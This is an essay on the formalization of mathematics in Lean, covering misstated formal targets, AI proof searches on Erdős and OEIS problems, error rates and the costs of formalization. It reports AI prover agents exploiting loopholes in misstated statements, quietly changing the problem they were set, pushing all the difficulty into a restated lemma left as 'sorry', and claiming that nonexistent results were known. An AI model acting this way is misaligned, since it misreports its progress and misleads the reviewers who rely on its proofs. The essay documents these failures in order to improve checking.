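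One solution is to inspect the proof of equivalence. An automatic audit in *SemantEq* rejected the model's proofs for all 104 non-equivalent pairs. With the best prompt, the model and audit together recognized 81.1% of the 407 equivalent pairs. A simpler search without a language model never accepted a non-equivalent pair in its test but recognized only 65.6% of the equivalent ones.

Failing to find a proof that two statements are equivalent doesn't show that they differ. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) makes this point about an earlier tool, BEq+, and presents a method that can certify that two statements are equivalent, certify that they aren't, or return "inconclusive".

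### Checking the line that uses the lemma

None of these comparisons would have caught the mistake about fₙ, because the Lean statement agreed with the paper's Lemma 3 and the mistake was in the next line. *FaithSieve* comes closer to what is needed, because it divides a written proof into small steps and turns each suspicious one into a separate claim for Lean. If a proof derives b from a and then c from b, proving that a implies c is not enough, since both written steps could still be wrong.

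FaithSieve uses Lean's result on a step only if an AI model judges that the formal claim matches the written one. It found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 81.4% of 350 olympiad proofs. When the researchers relaxed the matching requirement, which let Lean check claims that differed from the written ones, accuracy fell to 70.9%, slightly below the 72.3% that the same AI model achieved by reading the proofs without Lean.

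The simplest precaution is to write the exact statement the prose relies on in Lean before anyone proves the lemma. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found that a similar step, in which experts fixed the intended objects and assumptions in advance, helped more than compiler feedback or access to libraries. This stopped AI agents from quietly changing the problem.

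The authors can then try to derive the needed statement from the lemma in Lean. If an AI prover ignores the lemma and proves the statement another way, the prose can still use the statement. If the prover fails, it is worth looking for a counterexample, as the review agents in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* do when they suspect that a formal statement is false. For the common bound, the constant functions fₙ = n are a counterexample.

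## Whether open problems can be stated correctly in advance

Mathematicians can write the exact Lean statement of an open problem years before anyone has a proof. Someone who writes a statement and its proof together can adjust the statement until the proof works, sometimes without noticing. That is impossible if other people fixed the statement earlier. Those people have also had time to read it, prove special cases and look for an easy way to refute it.

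Three announcements in 2026 benefited from problem statements written in advance. Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. He also announced a solution to the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on the Google DeepMind repository of the same name, formal proofs confirmed both results against statements already in the repository. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code also used the repository's statement, changing only notation and similar details.

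An early statement can still be wrong, and an AI prover may find a loophole that its author never noticed.

### How the repository works

Google DeepMind released Formal Conjectures in May 2025. By November 2026 it held 7,559 statements: 1,642 open conjectures, 2,923 solved research problems, and 2,994 supporting statements. Most of the supporting statements test definitions, as the short examples in the Liquid Tensor Experiment did. For instance, the definition of density comes with a proof of the density of the even numbers.

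People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, also regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements. When it succeeds on an open problem, the usual reason is a mistake in the statement.

Contributors correct mistakes in the current version but never change a released snapshot. A fix goes into the next numbered release, so anyone reporting a result has to say which release it refers to. Corrections also go back to the original sources. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős, regularly rewords entries after someone has tried to formalize them.

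A proof counts only if it proves exactly the stored statement from the standard axioms. Tools such as comparator can check this. A person then examines the statement again, because the proof may have settled something other than the intended problem.

Questions that ask for a number need an extra precaution. Suppose the solver has to replace `sorry` with the answer in `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`. Lean would accept either 1, as a fraction, or 0, as a natural number, because the kind of division it uses depends on both sides of the equation. Contributors to the repository therefore declare the type of the answer separately, before the solver fills it in.

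### Where the statements went wrong

Contributors have fixed 291 misstatements. The table groups them by where the mistake came from.

| Origin of the mistake | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | 252 | "All coefficients are odd" included the infinitely many zeros above a polynomial's degree, so no polynomial qualified |
| Convention the source left unstated | 23 | A problem about sets of numbers up to N was meant only for large N |
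| The source itself | 16 | Erdős problem 728 |

The second example is problem 58 on a list by Ben Green. Let A and B be sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 elements. The question is whether some sum a + b must be composite. The first Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. But if N = 1, both sets can be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. Anyone could therefore have disproved the Lean statement in a few lines without settling Green's problem.

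In Erdős problem 728, the Lean code matched a source that was wrong. The problem asked whether, for all positive numbers ε and C, there are positive whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both greater than εn, such that

a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! and a + b > n + C·log n.

Taken literally, the problem is easy. Let n = 1 and b = a + 1, and choose any a greater than ε. Then a + b − n is 2a, and (2a)!/(a!·(a + 1)!) is a Catalan number, which is always a whole number. The last condition holds because log 1 = 0. The answer is therefore yes for every ε and C.

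The corrected version also requires a + b < n + C′·log n, where C′ can be any number greater than C, and restricts ε to small values. If n = 1, a + b must now be less than 1, so the easy solution no longer works. Another shortcut is to set a = n, which makes the divisibility automatic for every b. This requires b to be greater than εn and less than C′·log n, which no n allows if C′ is at most ε, because log n is always less than n.

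The restriction on ε is also needed. If ε were 1, a + b would be greater than 2n, and no n could satisfy the upper bound when C′ is at most 1.

A reviewer who compared the first Lean version with its source would have found that they agreed. To notice the flaw, the reviewer would have had to try to solve the problem or know what Erdős was interested in.

### The May 2026 proof search

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) reported the first large test against these targets in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. They ran an AI agent, AlphaProof Nexus, on all 353 Lean statements of open Erdős problems that the repository held in early February. It proved or disproved nine (2.5%), for a few hundred dollars each. Experts on the team checked each solved statement against the original problem.

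Some of the agent's first answers were to the wrong question. Erdős problem 125 concerns numbers of the form a + b, where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and b has only those digits in base 4. The problem is to determine whether these sums have positive density, meaning roughly that they make up a positive share of all whole numbers.

A set has a natural density only if its share of the numbers up to N settles toward a single value as N grows, but the share may keep rising and falling. The set's lower density is the lowest value that the share keeps approaching, and its upper density is the highest. The agent first found a proof about natural density. The problem now specifies lower density, which the agent went on to prove is zero.

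The same word caused more trouble in the first part of problem 741, which asks whether one can split certain sets into two pieces and keep a density property. The word could plausibly mean natural, upper or lower density. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that the agent disproved the version with natural density and proved the one with upper density. The version with lower density is still open.

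Something similar happened with problem 57 on Green's list, about two families of functions. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample to the intended problem, and the agent proved that it worked.

In these cases, people settled on the final statement after seeing a proof of another version, which removes some of the benefit of fixing it in advance. Google DeepMind also both maintains the repository and built the agent, and several people worked on both. The people who set the target were therefore less separate from the people who claimed the result than they were for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. But the repository is public, so anyone can look up what changed and when.

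Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements belong to seven problems, and they consider only four of the problems unambiguously resolved. Problem 741 is marked as solved, subject to the choice of density. The agent settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and proved only a variant of problem 138, so both remain open.

The agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words and ended in `sorry`. Telling it not to do this didn't help. It also left lemmas unproved, claiming they were known results, but people who looked for these results found that they didn't exist. With a strict target, neither kind of file counts as a success, but someone who accepted partial formalizations could have mistaken either for substantial progress.

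### Later results against fixed targets

Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran their agent on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). An AI system had written the Lean statements. As a check on these statements, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct first few terms of its sequence. The agent proved 44 conjectures that people then judged to be correctly stated and previously unproved.

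*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) takes this to mean that people reviewed all the solved conjectures and found no misstatements. But the original wording would also fit a review that discarded some solutions and kept 44, so it is weak evidence that the statements had no mistakes.

Adamczewski gave the same 492 statements to general-purpose AI models with simple tools. The table compares the results with those from the Erdős problems.

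| Targets | Published | System | Solved | Spending limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 353 Erdős statements | May 2026 | AlphaProof Nexus | 9 (2.5%) | Not set in dollars |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | May 2026 | AlphaProof Nexus | 44 (9%) | Not set in dollars |
| The same 492 | August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 (30%) | $50 |
| 100 of the 492 | August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 44 (44%) | $200 |
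| 68 selected Erdős conjectures | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 (3%) | $300 |

Adamczewski did not recheck the OEIS statements and thinks that at least some are probably wrong. If 5% of them had a loophole and Claude Opus 4.8 found every one, loopholes would account for about 25 of its 147 solutions. When Adamczewski rechecked the 147 proofs with comparator, it rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two other proofs that the first checker had run out of resources to verify, leaving a total of 144.

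Adamczewski and Bloom were more selective. Bloom chose problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Fifty of the 68 Lean statements came from Formal Conjectures, and an AI pipeline wrote the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. When a problem could be read in several ways, he picked the reading that seemed closest to its spirit, usually the hardest.

One problem did not fit the format. The goal is to find the smallest number of colors needed to color the plane so that any two points at distance 1 have different colors. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has three conjectures, one for each number.

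In further attempts with larger budgets, which cost over $220,000 in total, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems. One solution disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1931 about sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. He conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed multiple of 2ⁿ.

A statement fixed in advance can also be weaker than what the proof shows. Another of the five problems is about infinite graphs that are nearly bipartite, in the sense that any subgraph with n vertices can be made bipartite by deleting at most f(n) edges. Astra proved that for some f that grows without limit, three colors are always enough for such a graph. The Lean theorem establishes only that such an f exists. Bloom's reading of the argument suggests that f can be about log n/log log n, but this more precise claim has no formal proof.

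### Why a solved problem needs a second look

Even a few defective statements can produce a large share of the apparent solutions. Suppose that 2% of the open problems in a collection have a loophole, that an AI system finds every loophole, and that it solves 2.5% of the other problems, about the rate in the May search. Then about 45% of its solutions would be spurious. If it solved 30% of the other problems, the share would be only about 6%. Rechecking a statement after a proof appears is therefore most important for collections of very hard problems.

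People who check a formal statement may still disagree about how it differs from the intended problem. In late 2025 Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to prove the repository's version of Erdős problem 124. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) says that Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős had intended. *Formal Conjectures* mentions only an unintended extra hypothesis, which the proof did not use. Both accounts could be right if the statement was also too weak for another reason.

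### What Lean can state so far

Some famous problems are very short in Lean. The Erdős–Straus conjecture says that for every n greater than 2, one can write 4/n as a sum of three different fractions of the form 1/x. It needs only basic arithmetic:

```lean
∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → ∃ x y z : ℕ, 1 ≤ x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧
    (4 / n : ℚ) = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z
```

Even here, leaving out the three characters `: ℚ` would make the conjecture provable in a few lines. They tell Lean to use fractions. Without them, Lean would divide natural numbers and round down. For n greater than 4, both sides of the equation would then be 0 when x, y and z are 2, 3 and 4. For n = 3 or n = 4, both sides would be 1 when x, y and z are 1, 2 and 3.

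Statements in other fields need far more preparation. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* reviews all 207 papers that the journal published from 2020 to mid-2026, apart from retractions and corrections, and rates how hard it would be to state each main theorem in Lean. The ratings run from 1, where Mathlib already has every definition, to 5, where defining the objects would be a major research project. The 50 theorems stated for the dataset, over ten months, were mostly the easier ones.

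| Difficulty of the statement | Papers | Stated in Lean | Formally proved by October 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| 2 | 37 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 56 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Almost two-thirds of the papers are rated 3 or higher. The team says that theorems in symplectic geometry, Lie theory and several other fields are often essentially impossible to state currently. They stated results from eight of the 13 papers in combinatorics but only two of the 29 on partial differential equations. Fixed targets are therefore available mainly in number theory, combinatorics and a few other fields.

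A statement can be much simpler than its proof. Several theorems in the dataset are elementary claims about finite groups, but their proofs use the classification of finite simple groups, whose own proof runs to more than 10,000 pages. Stating the classification takes much more work than stating these theorems, because one has to define every family of groups on its list as well as 26 exceptional groups.

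The Hodge conjecture is hard to state for a similar reason. The proposed statement depends on more than 10,000 lines of code, and a mistake in them could change its meaning without visibly changing the final line. Readers probably learn more about such a statement from proofs of known special cases than from the final line.

### How often the statements are wrong

Before the AI audits, 11 of the 50 *Annals* statements (22%) contained mistakes by the formalizers. The audits found missing assumptions in seven of the papers themselves, and human reviewers had noticed slips in two others, so nine of the 50 papers (18%) were not quite right as printed.

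A theorem about Galois groups, for example, is false for polynomials of degree 2. The paper on the Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture omits the condition that its set A be nonempty. Another paper defines a constant as the "least real number" with a certain property, but there is no least one, and the author meant the greatest.

Formal Conjectures includes a frozen set of 100 statements, half of them solved research problems and the rest mostly tests. An audit after their release found 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems and at least as hard as the intended ones, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak. At most two of the weak ones had a trivial shortcut. The maintainers describe 14% as a lower bound because the audit may have missed some mismatches.

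The number of corrections is a less useful measure. The *Annals* team counted 511 fixes to 3,604 statements in the repository in October, while the repository's paper gives 291 fixes and 7,559 statements. The two counts must measure different things, and neither includes undiscovered mistakes.

Older benchmarks for AI provers have many defects as well. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, most of which a person must judge. In 398 cases, a program confirmed a serious defect, such as a false statement or contradictory hypotheses. These numbers do not give an error rate, because several versions contain the same problems. Half of the 398 cases came from one benchmark that declared axioms.

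One problem in that benchmark was wrong in two ways. Its source gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The formula should have x and u swapped. The Lean version had the same mistake and left out the definition of u, so the formula had to hold for every whole number u.

These cases are hard to judge, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues seem to have misjudged one. A textbook exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space asks for a subspace U that T maps onto the whole range of T and that meets the null space of T only at 0. They call the Lean version faulty because it omits "finite-dimensional", which they consider essential. But the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, implies that such a subspace exists in every vector space, so the Lean version is true and more general than the exercise.

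Defects in statements can make AI provers look better or worse than they are. Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In another benchmark, many statements had been too easy, and the provers' scores fell after people repaired those statements.

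Mistakes that make a statement too easy are likely to be found sooner than mistakes that make it false. Someone will soon prove a statement that is too easy, and anyone who inspects the proof may notice the mistake. A false statement can go unnoticed for much longer if provers try only to prove it. Formal Conjectures and the two benchmarks by Adamczewski reduce this risk by also accepting disproofs.

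## How much confidence partial checking adds, and at what cost

Suppose that each step i of a written proof has a chance pᵢ of being wrong, and that errors in different steps are independent. The chance that the whole proof is right is then the product of the factors (1 − pᵢ). Formally proving one step removes that step's factor, but the formal lemma may not match what the written proof requires at that step. If the chance of a mismatch is q, the product gains a factor of (1 − q).

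The following numbers are only an illustration. Both example proofs have 41 steps and start with about the same chance of being right.

| Proof | Nothing formalized | One step formalized, q = 0 | One step formalized, q = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doubted step at 20%, forty steps at 0.5% | 65.5% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| Forty-one steps at 1% | 66.2% | 66.9% | 64.9% |

Formalizing one lemma removes almost half of the risk in the first proof and almost none in the second. No study has directly tested whether real proofs resemble the first or the second.

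The last number in the table comes from treating every mismatch as fatal, which makes it look as though a formal proof can damage a written one. It can't. Some mismatches are fatal, as when a lemma bounds each function separately and the next line needs one bound for all of them. Others only make the check irrelevant, so the step stays as doubtful as it was. If all mismatches were of this second kind, the last column would be 81.3% and 66.9%.

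Whether a mismatch is fatal matters much more when there are many lemmas. Suppose somebody formalizes all 41 steps of the evenly risky proof separately and leaves the links between them in prose. With q at 3%, the chance that everything is right is about 29% if every mismatch is fatal and about 99% if none is. In a complete formal proof, Lean checks the links too, and only the final statement can fail to match, so the chance is at least 97%. This is a good reason to connect formal lemmas to each other before adding more.

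### When errors are not independent

Steps that share a lemma can fail together. If ten of the routine steps can go wrong only when one common lemma does, and that lemma has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is 99.5%. The model assumes the steps are independent, which would give 95.1%, so it underestimates the reliability of such a proof. Shared dependence also makes errors occur in groups, as when one wrong sign led OpenAI to withdraw three papers.

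Mismatches between code and prose also cluster. Bai and colleagues come closest to measuring q. Their experts judged 21 of Paper2Lean's 494 statements (4.3%) unfaithful, although the counts for the individual papers add up to 24 of 497. All the mismatches were in seven of the 20 papers, which left 13 with none. If mismatches were independent, only about seven papers would have had none. A reader who finds one bad statement in a repository should probably expect more.

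One likely reason is that the same AI model often writes the code and checks it. In Paper2Lean, GPT-5.6-Terra did both. In one failure, the agent that checked meanings approved a Lean theorem that did not state the claim it was meant to formalize. The claim, a remark in a 2015 paper, is about a path x(t) already known to converge weakly. It says that the distance from x(t) to its limit also shrinks to 0 if a function Φ has a certain property. The property is that whenever a sequence converges weakly to a point, and the values of Φ converge to its value there, the distance shrinks to 0 as well. The Lean theorem leaves out the path and only concludes the property it assumes, so its entire proof is `id`, the function that returns its input.

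Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the run that produced the company's Fermat proof, records one model making the same mistake twice in an evening. Multiplying by a number r can send different points on an elliptic curve to the same point, so r·f = r·g does not imply f = g. Claude canceled such a multiplication while checking one of its own statements, and noticed the error. About two and a half hours later, another agent objected to a lemma that Claude had approved by the same faulty reasoning.

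The second agent was also Claude, so copies of a model can catch each other's mistakes. It seems to help if they use different methods. That morning, a reviewer had approved another false lemma by a general argument, and a second agent found the counterexample by calculating a specific case. But two reviews by one model tend to catch fewer mistakes than two independent reviews. If each review misses half of the mistakes, two independent reviews together miss a quarter, but two reviews that miss the same mistakes still miss half.

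In the model, every error also invalidates the proof, but many errors can be repaired without losing the theorem. Garg found no fatal mistake in the papers he formalized. He found small bugs, unstated assumptions and true theorems with incorrect proofs, and his AI agent found new proofs of those theorems. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues found a counterexample to a lemma in the published proof about selector processes, though the theorem may still be true.

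If four in five errors are repairable, the proof with one doubted step starts with a 92% chance that its *theorem* is true, and formalizing that step raises the chance to 96%. This is a gain of four percentage points, compared with 16 for the chance that the proof is right as written. Someone who only wants to use the theorem therefore gains less from a partial check than someone who wants to reuse the argument.

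### What formalization cost when people did it

In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a working week. The Kepler project took 20 work-years between 2003 and 2014 (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*).

Partial formalization was expensive too. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) notes that Buzzard received a five-year grant of about £934,000 for a plan that would still have assumed the results known in the 1980s.

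*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* uses the 2005 estimate to conclude that AI has cut the cost of formalization by four orders of magnitude. It assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long to formalize as a textbook page, which gives 132,800 hours for OpenAI's 166-page paper, and compares this with the 17 hours that the Lean proof took. But the first figure is human labor, and the second is elapsed time for an AI system. The post doesn't estimate what the computing cost, so the comparison shows how much faster formalization has become but not how much cheaper.

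### Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest complete formalization of a known proof is that of Fermat's Last Theorem from September 2026, which has 13 million lines and took Claude 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, it uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems and follows a simplified version of Wiles's argument. People contributed little beyond occasional suggestions about priorities.

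Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had proved. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, which keeps a graph of theorem statements and shows which ones still need proofs. The agents were still bad at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening.

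For most of the run, the project was a very large partial formalization. Prove2Me checks each proof separately, using only the statements of the theorems that proof cites. When the last gap closed, on the evening of August 17, one agent insisted on describing the theorem as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team then recompiled every theorem outside the platform and built everything as a single Lean project. Comparator and nanoda both accepted the result.

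A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes, or about 560 core-hours, on a 96-core machine like the one Anthropic lent Buzzard. Anyone can repeat the check in principle, but few mathematicians own such a machine.

Anthropic says the Fermat run used about six billion output tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes. At the rates AI companies charge for metered use, two smaller projects, by Soltani Moakhar and colleagues and by Garg, would have cost about $275 and $240 per million output tokens, including the text the models read. At those prices, the Fermat run would have cost $1.4 million to $1.7 million. The true figure could be quite different, because Anthropic used an internal model, which may have read more or less text for each token it wrote. The Kepler project's 20 work-years would also cost $1.5 million at $75,000 each, so the largest saving may have been in time.

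### What a research paper costs now

Formalizing an ordinary paper costs far less. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) describes formalizing several substantial results on $200-a-month subscriptions. A 145-page paper he had written with Vlad Vicol took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines of code. A classical theorem on the regularity of fluid flows took about 48 hours and 414,000 lines. He uses cheap models for most of the code, which get about 80% of it right, and stronger models to fix the rest.

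Armstrong already had experience with Lean, but such experience no longer seems essential. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, present a basic set of prompts that they say works for any paper under 150 pages that needs nothing beyond Mathlib. Traytel (2026), in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, had Claude formalize the main result of a recent paper in financial mathematics, a subject about which he says he is "quite clueless". The work took three weeks on a consumer subscription and produced over 100,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle.

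| Formalization | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | 2003–2014 | About 20 work-years |
| Buzzard's reduction of Fermat to 1980s results (planned) | 5 years | Grant of about £934,000 |
| Anthropic's proof of Fermat | 11 days | About six billion output tokens |
| Vinogradov's Three Primes Theorem | 3 days | Three personal subscriptions |
| Armstrong and Vicol's paper | About 36 hours | Subscriptions at $200 a month |
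| Relative arbitrage, in Isabelle | 3 weeks | One personal subscription |

Subscriptions hide much of the cost. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues paid about $1,200 over six months for work on seven papers that would have cost $13,681 at metered prices, or nearly $2,000 a paper. Garg's first 13 papers, with about five more in progress, came to $16,416 at metered prices, or roughly $900 to $1,300 each. He says an academic budget can cover his project only because OpenAI subsidizes the subscriptions heavily. At metered prices, formalizing all 722 of OpenAI's October papers would cost around a million dollars, if the necessary definitions existed.

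A paper's length is a poor predictor of how many tokens it takes to formalize. Among the papers that Bai and colleagues formalized, a nine-page paper took 11 million tokens, a ten-page paper took 84 million, and a 43-page paper took 80 million.

Leaving results unproved does not reliably save money, because a demanding paper can cost more to formalize in part than a self-contained one costs to formalize completely. In the project of Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, the two formalizations that assume no unproved results cost $1,240 and $1,697. The five that still rely on unproved results cost between $438 and $4,527, with an average of about $2,150. The papers differed too much for a fair comparison, and finishing the five would have cost more.

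Missing definitions are often the reason partial formalization takes so much work. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading AI models on 341 formalization tasks from 24 advanced sources. Success depended less on the field than on whether a model could build the missing definitions and supporting lemmas. An author may need most of these to state even one step in Lean.

The need for shared definitions weakens the case for formalizing a single step. In the proof with one doubted step, if all 41 steps take equal work and need no preparation, formalizing the doubted one takes about 2% of the total effort and removes 47% of the risk (with q at 0). If shared definitions account for half of the total effort, formalizing that step takes about 51%, and it probably makes sense to formalize the rest too.

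### Is partial formalization only a stage on the way?

Asher argues that autoformalization now works at scale and that people should use it to formalize all known mathematics. Hales reports that Jared Lichtman has started a project with that aim. On this view, partial formalization was mainly a response to a shortage of labor, and the shortage is ending. Current practice gives this view some support. Armstrong's agents write the most important statements in Lean and freeze them before filling in the proofs, so the formalization in each of his projects stays partial for only a day or two.

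The argument is convincing for a recent paper in a field that Mathlib covers well. If a complete formal proof takes two days and costs part of a subscription fee, an author who formalizes only one lemma should explain why.

It is much less convincing where the definitions are missing. Besides the two papers for which Garg assumed results from complexity theory, two more in his library remain partly formalized. One needs tools for random arrival processes, and the other needs a convergence theorem for an optimization method. Most of the main theorems in the *Annals* survey would take substantial work even to state formally. AI systems can write missing definitions, but a person then has to check them.

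A recent formalization of the classification of finite simple groups shows how hard it can be to check that a formal statement is right. Buzzard reports on Xena that Axiom announced a complete formal proof, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. He has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence that the list leaves no group out, since a proof would be impossible if one were missing. It is weaker evidence that the definitions are not too broad, because extra groups on the list would make the theorem easier to prove.

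Large formal proofs are also hard to reuse. About two weeks after the Fermat run, Claude assessed its own code and estimated that a fifth of the lines in the proof files were exact copies of declarations elsewhere. Moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 had required individual repairs to 19% of the proof files. According to its documentation, the code should not be cited for the general versions of the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and others. It proves only the special cases needed for Fermat's Last Theorem, so someone whose paper relies on Mazur's full theorem still has to assume it.

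Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues (2026) support formalizing mathematics on a large scale but worry about the rush. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, they warn that a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage. Generating more code also doesn't help people read it faster. Liehr and colleagues used a game to teach people in their field to read Lean. An AI model produced two formal versions of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and the players had to find the error. Most authors have had no such practice, and Garg doubts that most users of his library will want to learn.

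Autoformalization is therefore likely to make partial formalization rarer in combinatorics and number theory well before symplectic geometry. A paper in a field like symplectic geometry may contain an algebraic identity or inequality that can already be stated in Lean, even though the full argument can't. Formalizing that part is still worthwhile if it is where an error is most likely, and it no longer takes someone a year of work.
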